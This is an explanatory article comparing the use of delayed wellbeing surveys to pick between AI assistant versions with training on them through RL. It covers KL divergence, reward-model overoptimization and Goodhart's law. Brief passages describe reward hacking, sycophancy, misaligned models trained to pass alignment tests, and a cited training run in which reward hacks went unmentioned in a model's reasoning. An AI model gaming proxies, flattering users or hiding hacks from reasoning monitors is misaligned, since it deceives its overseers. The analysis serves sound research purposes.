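# Delayed wellbeing outcomes in AI assistants: selecting between model versions or training individual responses

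## What does it mean to select on delayed outcomes, and what does it mean to train on them?

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude judge them mostly by immediate results: whether an answer is correct, whether the user liked it, and whether the user came back. A delayed wellbeing outcome is a measure of how a user is doing, such as life satisfaction or loneliness, taken weeks or months after their conversations with the assistant. A developer can use these outcomes to choose between finished versions of its assistant. It can also use them in training to change how the assistant responds.

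Delayed outcomes are worth collecting because an answer that pleases a user now may not be useful to them over time. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The comforting reply (they're probably just busy) isn't wrong on its own. Repeated over weeks, it can delay an honest look at the situation, and ratings of single replies won't capture that harm. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. Expertise is not quite wellbeing, but that harm also appeared long after anyone would have asked for a rating.

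### How an assistant is made and released

Development starts with pretraining, in which a neural network is trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but does not yet work well as an assistant. The later steps vary by company, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes its own in unusual detail.

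OpenAI first tunes the base model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes responses to a prompt and reward signals rate each one. The training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. This repeats over a great many prompts. OpenAI's reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. How much each signal counts relative to the others also shapes the model's final behaviour.

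This form of RL depends on ratings that arrive almost immediately. They often come from a reward model, a second model that estimates how good a response is, so that training doesn't have to wait for a person to rate it. Pausing training for three months after every response to find out how the user's life is going would be impractical.

Training produces a candidate version that the company could release. This is either a finished model or a model with a particular setting or system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message). For its updates to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, OpenAI tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them into one candidate. Staff tested that candidate on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, ran safety evaluations, and had experienced colleagues talk to it informally. If it did well,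 they ran an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the results. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses shown side by side, and usage patterns before deciding whether to launch.

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, about one every ten weeks. The last, in April 2025, passed its A/B test but was so flattering that the company began withdrawing it within days. None of the A/B measures that OpenAI lists tracks how users were doing months later.

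### What the delayed measures look like

A developer would probably start with one of the questionnaires psychologists already use to measure wellbeing. The best known is the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which Ed Diener and three co-authors published in 1985. Respondents rate five statements, such as "In most ways, my life is close to my ideal", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The ratings add up to a total between 5 and 35, according to a summary by the Harvard School of Public Health. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *The Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS)*, the scale has no time frame. People judge their lives as a whole, including their marriage, health and rent, so an assistant is one of very many influences on the total.

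Butler and Kern's *The PERMA-Profiler* (2016) measures wellbeing in more detail. It has three questions for each of five domains (positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment) and eight more on overall wellbeing, negative emotion, loneliness and physical health. Respondents get a profile across the domains. This detail is useful for comparing versions of an assistant, but it can make choosing between them harder, because one version might do better on accomplishment and worse on relationships. The developer would then have to decide which matters more, and should make that decision before seeing the results.

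Loneliness can also serve as an outcome in its own right. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. After the two weeks, the fourteen-day group was less lonely than the one-day group (an estimated effect of −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference was still there two weeks after they had gone back to using AI (−0.16, p = 0.02). So a randomized experiment can detect the effect of a change in AI use on a wellbeing measure two weeks later, though the p-values here were not far below the usual 0.05 threshold. The experiment also compared using AI with not using it, which is about as large a contrast as one can arrange, and two versions of the same assistant presumably differ much less.

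Developers have started to gather this kind of data from their own users. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) covers about 2,000 Claude users and found that their wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used it. The journalist Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* that 2,192 people answered in March and 624 of them (28%) answered again in September. Average life satisfaction barely changed between the two surveys. Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales, and it acknowledges that an observational study cannot show whether AI use affects wellbeing or the other way round. It did not randomly assign people to different versions of Claude, so the results give no grounds for preferring one version to another. The study does show that a developer can link survey answers to usage records,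 and that most respondents may not answer a second survey.

### The two uses defined

Selection means using an outcome only to decide which candidate version to release or reject. Each version's score is an average over the people who used it, and users' survey answers don't change any model's weights. Selection happens once per release, which at OpenAI's pace in 2024 and 2025 would have been about five times a year.

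Training on delayed outcomes means using them to score individual responses or conversations, then using RL to change the model's weights based on those scores. The weights change at every step of the training run, and a run can have thousands of steps.

The distinction does not depend on the size of the effect or on how the candidates were made. A developer who uses a survey to choose between two system prompts is selecting, even if the prompts produce very different assistants. Adjusting the weights slightly in response to the same survey is training. If each candidate has already gone through long RL on other reward signals, choosing between them by survey is still selection with respect to the survey.

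In this invented example, a developer has four candidate versions, A, B, C and D, and a group of users who have agreed to take part in a study. It randomly assigns each user to one version for 90 days, during which the user receives about 500 responses, or five to six a day. On the last day, everyone fills in the Satisfaction With Life Scale. The figures are round numbers chosen for convenience.

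To select a version, the developer averages the survey totals for each one and compares the four averages. If version C has the highest average, the developer releases C and shelves the rest. Some participants will have divorced or been promoted during those 90 days, but because they were assigned to versions at random, the four groups differ in such events only by chance. The developer needs only each participant's survey total and assigned version, A to D, and does not need to know what anyone talked about with the assistant.

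Training on the same survey requires more information, because RL needs a score for each response. Suppose one user of version C scores 27 out of 35, well above the average, after receiving 500 responses, including a few about a quarrel with a sister, dozens about spreadsheets, and one about lentil soup. The crudest solution is to give all 500 the same high score, so that training makes every one of them more likely. The developer would hope that, over enough users, the scores for irrelevant responses cancel out, because those responses are as common among contented people as among unhappy ones, while the responses that helped still score higher. Working out which earlier responses caused a later outcome is called credit assignment. At 500 responses per user, a thousand completed surveys give the developer a thousand total scores to spread over half a million responses.

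With a new version every ten weeks, the model that wrote the responses may also be out of service before the 90-day scores come in. The developer can still apply the scores to the old responses, or use them to train a reward model that predicts survey totals from the text of a conversation. The reward model lets RL run at its normal speed, but RL then optimizes the predicted total, which may be wrong in ways that the survey was not.

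### Who wants which

Anderson and colleagues propose that follow-up measurements taken days or weeks after a conversation, with the user's consent, "first be used for evaluation and, where validated, as training signals". They think providers should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that the provider optimizes and evaluates for long-term wellbeing. The default assistant could stay as it is. They also want providers to rerun the same wellbeing evaluations after every major update, which would give a developer much of what it needs to select between model versions.

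Anderson and colleagues mention the Satisfaction With Life Scale and the PERMA-Profiler as tools for study-level evaluation, and nowhere suggest rewarding single responses for a user's life satisfaction. The outcomes they would like to train towards are more closely tied to the conversation, such as less regret about a decision or steady progress towards a goal, and some of the signals they propose involve no delay. A person can say whether they regret taking a piece of advice, but hardly anyone could say how much it affected their satisfaction with life. An argument for training on delayed outcomes may therefore hold for regret but not for a life-satisfaction survey.

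Denton and colleagues at Google Research and Google DeepMind argue that social scientists' evidence on the long-term effects of AI use generally appears after a model has been built and rarely informs the objectives, training data or evaluations that shape the next one. They say this is hard to fix because diary studies and panels that follow people over months do not scale well. Long-term outcomes are also difficult to trace to particular model behaviours, because other things in users' lives affect those outcomes too. They still think the field should build the means to convert such evidence into "scalable optimization objectives, metrics, and data constraints".

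That phrase covers both uses. Developers train on an optimization objective, but they could use a metric only to compare finished versions. The difficulty of tracing outcomes to behaviours also matters much more for training than for selection. With random assignment, a developer can tell whether version C is better than version B without knowing which of C's behaviours made the difference. A training signal for individual responses has to identify those behaviours.

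Denton and colleagues warn of a problem seen in recommender systems, the software that picks what people see on video and social media platforms. Platforms first optimized for clicks and views, found that these diverged from users' longer-term interests, and moved to "long-term value". But they mostly measured that value by whether people kept using the platform, which can make compulsive use worse. The longer time horizon did not help much because platforms were still measuring the wrong outcome.

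Anderson and colleagues raise the objection, without attributing it to anyone, that outcomes measured over months are too noisy and privacy-sensitive to train on. Follow-up surveys can be biased, few people may answer them, and what they measure may apply to only one area of life. Collecting outcomes on a large scale might also tempt companies into surveillance. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult, but reply that developers already optimize for dense proxies (measurable stand-ins for what they care about), such as engagement and retention. Those proxies may also affect people's lives in the long run, and nobody audits them for such effects. They therefore think it is better to collect a small amount of outcome data, with consent and privacy protections.

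This is a good reply to someone who would rather not measure wellbeing at all, but it is less convincing against the point about noise. Engagement may be a poor target, but that does not make a 90-day survey informative about a single response. The privacy concern is also stronger for training, because the developer has to link a person's answers about their life to what they told the assistant. For selection, the developer can keep the two separate.

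Selection has a weakness similar to one that Anderson and colleagues describe for product design. In the same paper, they argue that better design could not make up for a model trained on short-term approval, because the design would keep working against the model's incentives. If versions A, B, C and D were all trained with rewards for agreeable answers, the survey can identify the least harmful of the four, but it cannot create a new version.

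### What the choice turns on

One could extend the noise objection to argue that choosing among a few model versions is the only statistically feasible use of delayed outcomes. Whether that is right, and whether a developer should want to train on delayed outcomes even if it could, depends on three questions.

1. How hard does each use push? Picking the best of four versions can only move the assistant as far as the best of the four. RL can keep moving it towards whatever raises the score. The distance a procedure covers in that direction is its optimization pressure.
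2. What goes wrong when the measure is imperfect? Every survey is a proxy, and proxies tend to become worse guides once someone optimizes them, a regularity that goes by the name of Goodhart's law. The developer in the example could be fooled by four averages or by half a million response scores, and the errors need not be of the same kind or size.
3. How much data does each use need? The four versions may differ so little in their effect on life satisfaction that even the comparison of averages takes more users than the developer can recruit. If so, selection is in trouble as well, and the case for it cannot rest on feasibility alone.

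## How much optimization pressure does each use apply?

Choosing among four versions applies very little optimization pressure, while RL can apply a great deal. Researchers usually quantify this pressure with KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how far a procedure has changed the probability of each possible result. To calculate it, they divide each result's new probability by its old one, take the natural logarithm, and average those logarithms over the results that the new distribution produces. The divergence is expressed in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and is zero if no probabilities have changed. If a procedure keeps only the best quarter of results, each of those becomes four times as likely, and the divergence is log 4, or 1.39 nats.

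According to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RL from human feedback includes a penalty on the KL divergence between the model in training and an earlier reference model. Researchers also compare this divergence across runs, because a very large value can mean that something has broken.

### Choosing the best of a few versions

Choosing a version is a case of best-of-n selection, in which n candidates are drawn and the one with the highest score is kept. The usual formula for its KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n.

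The formula follows from ranking all possible candidates on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. For the best of n draws to land at rank u, one draw must land there and the other n−1 must fall below it, so the probability density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density. This equals log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u, and for the best of n draws the average of log u is −1/n.

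OpenAI's April 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a rougher way to remember it. Best-of-n is something like taking the top 1/n of the distribution, which would give a KL divergence of log n nats. The true figure is a little lower because the best sample sometimes falls below the top 1/n.

To estimate how much those nats could improve wellbeing, suppose that the true effects of possible versions follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected gain from picking the best of n versions is then the expected maximum of n normal draws, which is listed in a University of Washington table.

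| Candidate versions | KL divergence K (nats) | Expected gain from picking the best | Ceiling, σ√(2K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56σ | 0.62σ |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03σ | 1.13σ |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.42σ | 1.55σ |

The last column is the most that any procedure could raise the mean of a normal distribution by moving it K nats. The most efficient way to raise the mean is to shift the whole distribution without changing its shape. A shift of δ produces a divergence of δ²/(2σ²) nats, so the largest gain possible with K nats is σ√(2K). Picking the best of four gains 1.03σ, close to the maximum of 1.13σ for its small divergence. Because of the square root, doubling the maximum gain takes four times the divergence.

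The σ in the table is the spread between versions, which may be tiny. Suppose the versions' true effects on Satisfaction With Life totals have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. A developer who knew those effects would gain about 0.2 points by releasing the best of four versions instead of a random one. A real developer has only noisy survey averages and will gain less, because part of the top version's measured lead is luck (the winner's curse).

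The square-root relationship does not require scores to be normally distributed. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives a ceiling of R√(K/2) on the expected gain for any score between zero and a maximum R, where K is the KL divergence. For a survey with a 30-point range and four versions, the ceiling is about 17 points, which is valid but too loose to be useful in practice.

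Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the KL formula is an upper bound, although earlier papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many draws one takes, but the formula keeps growing. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, also gives the expression as a bound. The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to include the same result twice. A developer could build an enormous number of different versions, so duplicates are not much of a concern and 0.64 nats is about right for four draws.

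One could also treat versions A, B, C and D as the only possibilities and compare the developer's choice with picking one at random. The divergence is then log 4, which is two bits (about 1.39 nats). *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) uses a closely related measure of how strongly a choice depends on noise in the data, the mutual information between the two (how much knowing one tells you about the other). For an analyst who reports the highest of m equally promising results, this is log m. So however many people fill in the survey, at most two bits of what they report can affect which version is released.

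Choosing among so few candidates also limits the harm that selection can do. The density n·uⁿ⁻¹ is never greater than n, so picking the best of four makes any kind of version at most four times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random pick. If one in a hundred of the versions a developer might build would seriously harm its users, choosing among four independently drawn candidates releases a harmful one at most 4% of the time, even if the survey favours harmful versions.

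### Small pressure can still mean a large change

All of these figures measure a shift relative to the pool of candidates. The 0.64 nats is the difference between releasing a random candidate and releasing the best of four. The chosen version could still behave very differently from the one people use now, because the candidates may already differ greatly from one another.

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) estimated the KL divergence between openly available language models in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the same 10,000 passages of text and reported the divergence in bits per byte of text. Small models that differed only in the random seed of their training were about 0.1 bits per byte apart. The median distance was 0.40 between a model and a fine-tuned copy,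 0.95 between random pairs of the same model type, and 2.2 between random pairs of different types.

Those per-byte differences add up over the length of a text. The passages averaged 972 bytes, so 0.40 bits per byte is roughly 270 nats per passage. Even the models that differed only by random seed were almost 70 nats apart. A developer who uses the survey to pick the best of four fine-tuned models may apply 0.64 nats of optimization pressure and still release a model hundreds of nats away from its predecessor.

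That difference would come almost entirely from the training that produced the candidates, not from the survey. The figure of 0.64 nats supports the claim that errors in the survey have had little opportunity to shape the assistant, but it is not evidence that a release is a small change. A developer still needs to test the candidates, as it would without a survey.

Another result from Kishino and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about using KL divergence to measure meaningful change. Storing a model's weights at 8-bit precision, which developers do to save memory and not to alter its behaviour, moved models by a median of 0.44 bits per byte. That is slightly more than fine-tuning did, although the two figures come from different sets of models.

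### What happened when researchers pushed harder

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the best-known measurements of heavier optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using models from the GPT-3 series. They studied what happens to a true objective as a proxy for it is optimized harder. Having people judge enough responses would have cost too much, so they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and defined its score, which they called the gold reward, as the true objective.

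The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses according to which was better. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They then optimized a language model against a proxy, using either best-of-n or RL, and checked the gold score along the way. In both cases the gold score first rose and later fell while the proxy score went on climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves:

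- Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- RL: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β sets how quickly further optimization reduces that improvement. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The RL curve bends more gently because log d grows more slowly than d. Its slope is infinite at zero, so it probably fails near the origin, as Gao and colleagues note. This limits its use here, because a developer who wanted to train only lightly on wellbeing outcomes would be working in that region.

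Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The new results fitted the curve well.

The paper includes an example of this search on a single prompt, a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of ten responses according to a small proxy was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of a hundred was about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. At 30,000 responses, the top answer was a pothole, and the gold score had recovered to 0.55. Gold scores on individual prompts fluctuate like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

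RL moved much further from the original model than best-of-n to get similar results, as measured by KL divergence. The divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, so it stays fairly close to the original model even with an enormous number of samples. Each RL step starts where the last one ended, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. According to OpenAI, RL on tasks such as summarization typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would have needed about 60,000 samples per prompt to diverge that far.

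RL's extra divergence did bring a benefit. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, RL began with a wider gap between the two but peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n. This is a point in favour of training. With a proxy that is easy to evaluate and tens of thousands of clean labels, the method that applies more optimization pressure can produce the better result, provided that someone stops it before the gold score falls.

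### Why nats are a poor way to compare the two

KL divergence is not a reliable way to compare optimization pressure between methods, so the figures of 0.64 nats for selection and 10 nats for RL don't show that RL pushes about sixteen times as hard. Gao and colleagues specifically warn against this use of KL divergence, and OpenAI writes that "not all nats are equal". A model can change in ways that have nothing to do with the reward, such as its choice of synonyms, and these changes add to the divergence without raising either score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding very few nats. More nats did mean more optimization within one method, but we don't know how to convert nats from one method to another.

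With WebGPT, OpenAI's web-browsing model, choosing the best of 64 answers beat the RL-trained model while applying only about 3.2 nats of optimization pressure. OpenAI suggests one possible reason is that the best-of-64 system could visit many more websites.

A second problem with applying these results to wellbeing surveys is that Gao and colleagues applied best-of-n to individual responses, while a developer choosing a version applies it to whole models. Their procedure chose again for every prompt, and the nats add up across prompts. Someone who receives 500 responses in 90 days, each the best of four, gets about 318 nats of optimization in total. A developer who chooses one of four versions applies 0.64 nats, because a single choice covers every response.

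Responses to one prompt are independent draws from the same model, whereas engineers built versions A to D on purpose, perhaps with very similar training, and nobody knows the distribution they came from. A reward model also gives the same response the same score every time, while a survey average would change if the developer recruited different users. We therefore can't use the parabola to predict when choosing among versions would start to do harm. It does suggest that the danger comes with large n, and few developers will ever have a thousand finished versions to choose from.

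A cruder comparison is still possible without an exchange rate. The number of candidates limits how much optimization pressure selection can apply, while RL has no limit unless the developer imposes one by stopping early or penalizing divergence. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, these two measures had much the same effect, since the gold score depended only on the KL divergence reached and the penalty worked like early stopping. They add that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. A developer can therefore keep the optimization pressure from RL low, but whether they should depends a good deal on how much outcome data there is.

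### How much data the pressure needs

Gao and colleagues found that training the proxy on more comparisons gave better gold scores, but they did not find a clean law for the effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since proposed that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget in nats. The smaller of log M and K sets the limit, so increasing only the larger one doesn't help.

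Their model is deliberately simple. There is a large set of possible responses, each with its own true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes some of them suitable answers, each with probability p. Someone compares M pairs of responses, without knowing in advance which are good or which prompt will come up, and records the better one in each pair. A policy then sees the prompt and all the comparisons and chooses a response. The gain is how much better that choice is, on average, than the choice of a base policy that knows nothing about rewards, and K is the average divergence between the two policies. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain cannot exceed

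σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K is the same as in the table of versions. The reward of the chosen response has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ under the base policy. Moving K nats away from the base policy can therefore raise the average reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, by a standard inequality. The smallest value of this bound over all t is σ√(2K).

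M sets a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those is no better than choosing at random. Only about 2pM of the compared responses will suit a given prompt. Even with access to their exact rewards, a policy could do no better than pick the best one, and the maximum of 2pM normal draws grows only as the square root of log(2pM).

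Aouad and colleagues also show that a version of best-of-n can come within a constant factor of this ceiling. The policy compares every pair among about √(2M) responses to get their full ranking. When a prompt arrives, it draws a random group of about eᴷ suitable responses from that set and chooses the highest-ranked. The same growth law holds when the labels are noisy, though the guaranteed gain then depends on how large the noise is relative to the real differences in reward.

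They tested the law with newer models in a set-up similar to Gao and colleagues'. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on up to 1,000 real user prompts with 300 pairs of responses each, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, tried values of n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached.

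For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks. A curve in √M explained 80.3% and a straight line in M 57.1%, so the data clearly rule out growth as fast as √M. Log M explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish it from √log M. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that made about a third of the labels wrong, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. It is safe to conclude that gains grow very slowly with data, and the exact form of the curve matters less.

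Aouad and colleagues did no RL training. Besides best-of-n, they tested a reweighting of the sampled responses that approximates the result of ideal RL with a KL penalty. A real training run could do worse. They also used no human judgments. The gold scores on the four test prompts they examined were not quite normally distributed, but the law still held fairly well.

### What this means for scarce wellbeing data

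Suppose a developer has outcome data worth 1,000 comparisons, and every comparison is relevant to every prompt (p = 1, the most favourable case). The data limit is then log 2,001, or 7.6 nats, and the ceiling on the gain is 3.9σ. Training out to 30 nats does not raise that ceiling, although the KL limit alone would have allowed 7.7σ. The extra training moves the model further in directions that the data can't support. Collecting a hundred times as much data would raise the ceiling only to 4.9σ.

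If each comparison is relevant to one prompt in a hundred, the limit for 1,000 comparisons drops to about 3 nats and 2.5σ. Such low relevance seems plausible for an assistant, since advice about a quarrel with a sister may be somewhat relevant to other family quarrels but barely relevant to questions about spreadsheets.

Even these figures are too favorable to a wellbeing survey. In the model, a comparison identifies the better of two responses, while a survey total covers 500 responses at once. A thousand surveys are therefore worth far fewer than a thousand comparisons of single responses. Training may also be hardly worth attempting below some minimum amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models of Gao and colleagues did barely better than chance, regardless of size. Aouad and colleagues used newer models, which may need less data.

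The law could be too pessimistic because its model treats rewards as independent, so learning that one response is good gives no information about any other. A pretrained reward model already captures some of what makes advice kind and honest, and might generalize from a few outcomes to many similar conversations. The experiment used pretrained reward models, and gains still grew slowly with data. But it did not test whether prior knowledge helps more when labels are as scarce and indirect as survey results.

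For selection, the same formula gives a data limit of log 13, or 2.6 nats, because a correct ranking of four versions amounts to six comparisons. This is well above the 0.64 nats that selection uses. So once the developer has enough users to rank the versions reliably, the small number of candidates and the small differences between them limit its gain. It could get more out of the survey by building more candidates, or more varied ones, although it would also have to measure each extra candidate. A developer that trains on the same survey would probably reach the data limit early in the run, and after that, better information about individual responses would help it more than further training.

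## How does Goodhart's law affect selection and training?

Alignment researchers have debated a very similar choice. A lab may have a test for misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The lab can discard the models that fail or train its models to pass. A short calculation suggests that the results can be quite different, even though training to pass may look like a stronger form of discarding failures.

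### Rejecting models or training them to pass

Suppose a lab has a list of training methods, and a model trained with a random method from the list has a 10% chance of being aligned. The lab also has a fairly good test, which 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those pass too. If the lab discards every model that fails and keeps the first that passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned.

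Now suppose the lab adds a penalty for failing the test to the training itself, and a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to its weights to pass while staying misaligned. Training will probably find that change, since it is the shortest way to remove the penalty. Almost every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned may be no better than the original 10%. That estimate is a guess about what training would do, unlike the 50%, which follows from the probabilities.

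Some evidence suggests that training on a measure can make it worse at detecting the behavior it is meant to track. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while the share of hacks not mentioned there rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

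The argument concerns tests of a model, so applying it to wellbeing surveys, which measure the people who use the model, is an inference. A survey also has no pass mark, and a developer would normally release the version with the highest average, not the first to clear a threshold. The same reasoning still applies, though. If nothing in the training of versions A to D depended on the survey, a high average is real evidence that a version is good for people. It is weaker evidence once training has aimed at a high average, because training may have raised the average without making the version better for people.

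Machine-learning researchers already work like this when they train models on one set of data and use another, the validation set, to choose between the finished models. They also use validation results to decide what to try next, so over many rounds selection becomes a little like training.

The reply to the argument accepts the arithmetic but points out that training changes two numbers, not one. Bayes' rule can be written in terms of odds:

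odds that a passing model is aligned = (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models) × odds that a model is aligned before testing

In the example, the ratio of pass rates is 9 and the odds before testing are 1 to 9, so a model that passes has even odds of being aligned. Training on the test may reduce the ratio to 1, and then a pass carries no information. But training may also produce more aligned models, particularly if it starts before a model has developed other goals. If it raised the base rate from 10% to 60%, a model would have a 60% chance of being aligned even with a useless test, compared with 50% for a model that passed the good test without this training. If the ratio only fell to 3, any base rate above 25% would be an improvement. In the worst case, misaligned models pass more often than aligned ones, and the lab would do better to ignore the test.

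Rejecting models is also expensive. Only 18% of the models in the example pass, so the lab would train between five and six on average to get one it could keep. With four candidates, there is a 45% chance that all of them fail. A weak test also hardly helps when aligned models are very rare. If 1% of models are aligned and the ratio is 2, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned.

The 50% figure also depends on the candidates being independent, which models from one lab are not. Suppose a lab's approach is equally likely to produce no aligned models or to produce aligned models a fifth of the time. The base rate is still 10%. If the lab keeps testing models until one passes, it will get a passing model in either case. That model is misaligned in the first case and has a 69% chance of being aligned in the second, so its overall chance of being aligned is about 35%.

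Versions A to D would probably share a base model, most of their training data and one team's beliefs about what users like. If all four make people slightly more dependent on the assistant, comparing them with each other will not show it. A comparison group that uses no assistant, or a much older one, might reveal the effect.

For wellbeing, which argument is stronger depends on the easiest way to raise the survey average. If the easiest way is to help people sleep, make up with a sister and see their friends, training on the survey raises the base rate and the reply is stronger. If it is to make people answer more cheerfully, the original argument is stronger. The answer probably differs between measures, and between light and heavy training, so it helps to look at the separate ways a proxy fails.

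### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy for it. They distinguish four kinds:

- Regressional: choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors in the measurement.
- Extremal: optimization reaches conditions in which the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
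- Causal: somebody acts on a thing that goes along with the goal, and the action itself breaks the connection.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the fact that somebody is using the proxy.

The kinds of Goodhart effect often occur together. Regressional and extremal effects need only selection, which means keeping the cases that score well and dropping the rest, while causal effects need an intervention. This division doesn't quite match the one between selecting on outcomes and training on them, because a developer who only selects can still draw a bad causal conclusion from the result and build the next version on it.

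### Regressional effects and the winner's curse

Suppose the true effects of possible versions on life satisfaction have a standard deviation of 0.03, measured in standard deviations of the survey total. (If totals vary between people by six or seven points, that is about 0.2 points on the Satisfaction With Life Scale.) The developer tests four versions on 2,500 users each. Each version's survey average then has a standard error of 1/√2,500, or 0.02, which is the typical error due to which users happened to be recruited.

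The measured averages differ both because the versions differ and because of this error, so their standard deviation is √(0.03² + 0.02²), or 0.036. The best of four normal draws is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer should expect the winner to score about 0.037 higher than an average version.

The true lead is smaller than the measured lead. According to Gao and colleagues' formula for normally distributed effects and errors, the expected true lead is the measured lead multiplied by the share of the total variance that comes from real differences. Here that share is 0.0009/0.0013, or 69%, so the expected true lead is 0.026. A developer with perfect knowledge of the four versions would have gained 0.031. Noise therefore reduces the actual benefit by 0.005, because the developer sometimes picks the wrong version, and makes the benefit look 0.011 larger than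 it is.

| Users per version | Standard error | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.060 | 0.016 |
| 2,500 | 0.02 | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
| Perfect knowledge | 0 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

The smallest study produces the largest measured lead and the smallest actual benefit. Adding candidates also inflates the measured lead. If the developer divided the same 10,000 users among sixteen versions, the winner would have an average measured lead of 0.088 but an actual benefit of 0.032. That benefit is slightly larger than with four versions, but the measured lead overstates it much more.

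The standard remedy is to measure the winner again in a fresh cohort, randomly divided between the winner and a comparison version. This estimate avoids the winner's curse because the new users' results played no part in choosing the winner. Over many releases, the second estimates would average 0.026, compared with 0.037 for the first. But one cohort of ordinary size can't establish that gap for a single release, because even with 2,500 new users on the winning version, the standard error is at least 0.02, nearly twice the gap.

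The developer can also correct the measured lead without new data, by multiplying it by 0.69. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, suggests that regressional effects seem the easiest kind to beat and advises "just use Bayes". For this correction, the developer needs to know how much versions really differ, and four averages give only a rough idea of that. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

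This effect is also fairly harmless in selection. With normal errors, a higher measured average always means a higher expected true effect, so the version with the highest average is still the best choice. This can change if very large errors are common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which form occurs depends on the tail of the error distribution, and that long tails make optimization more likely to backfire. The sampling error in an average over 2,500 bounded survey totals is very close to normal and has no long tail.

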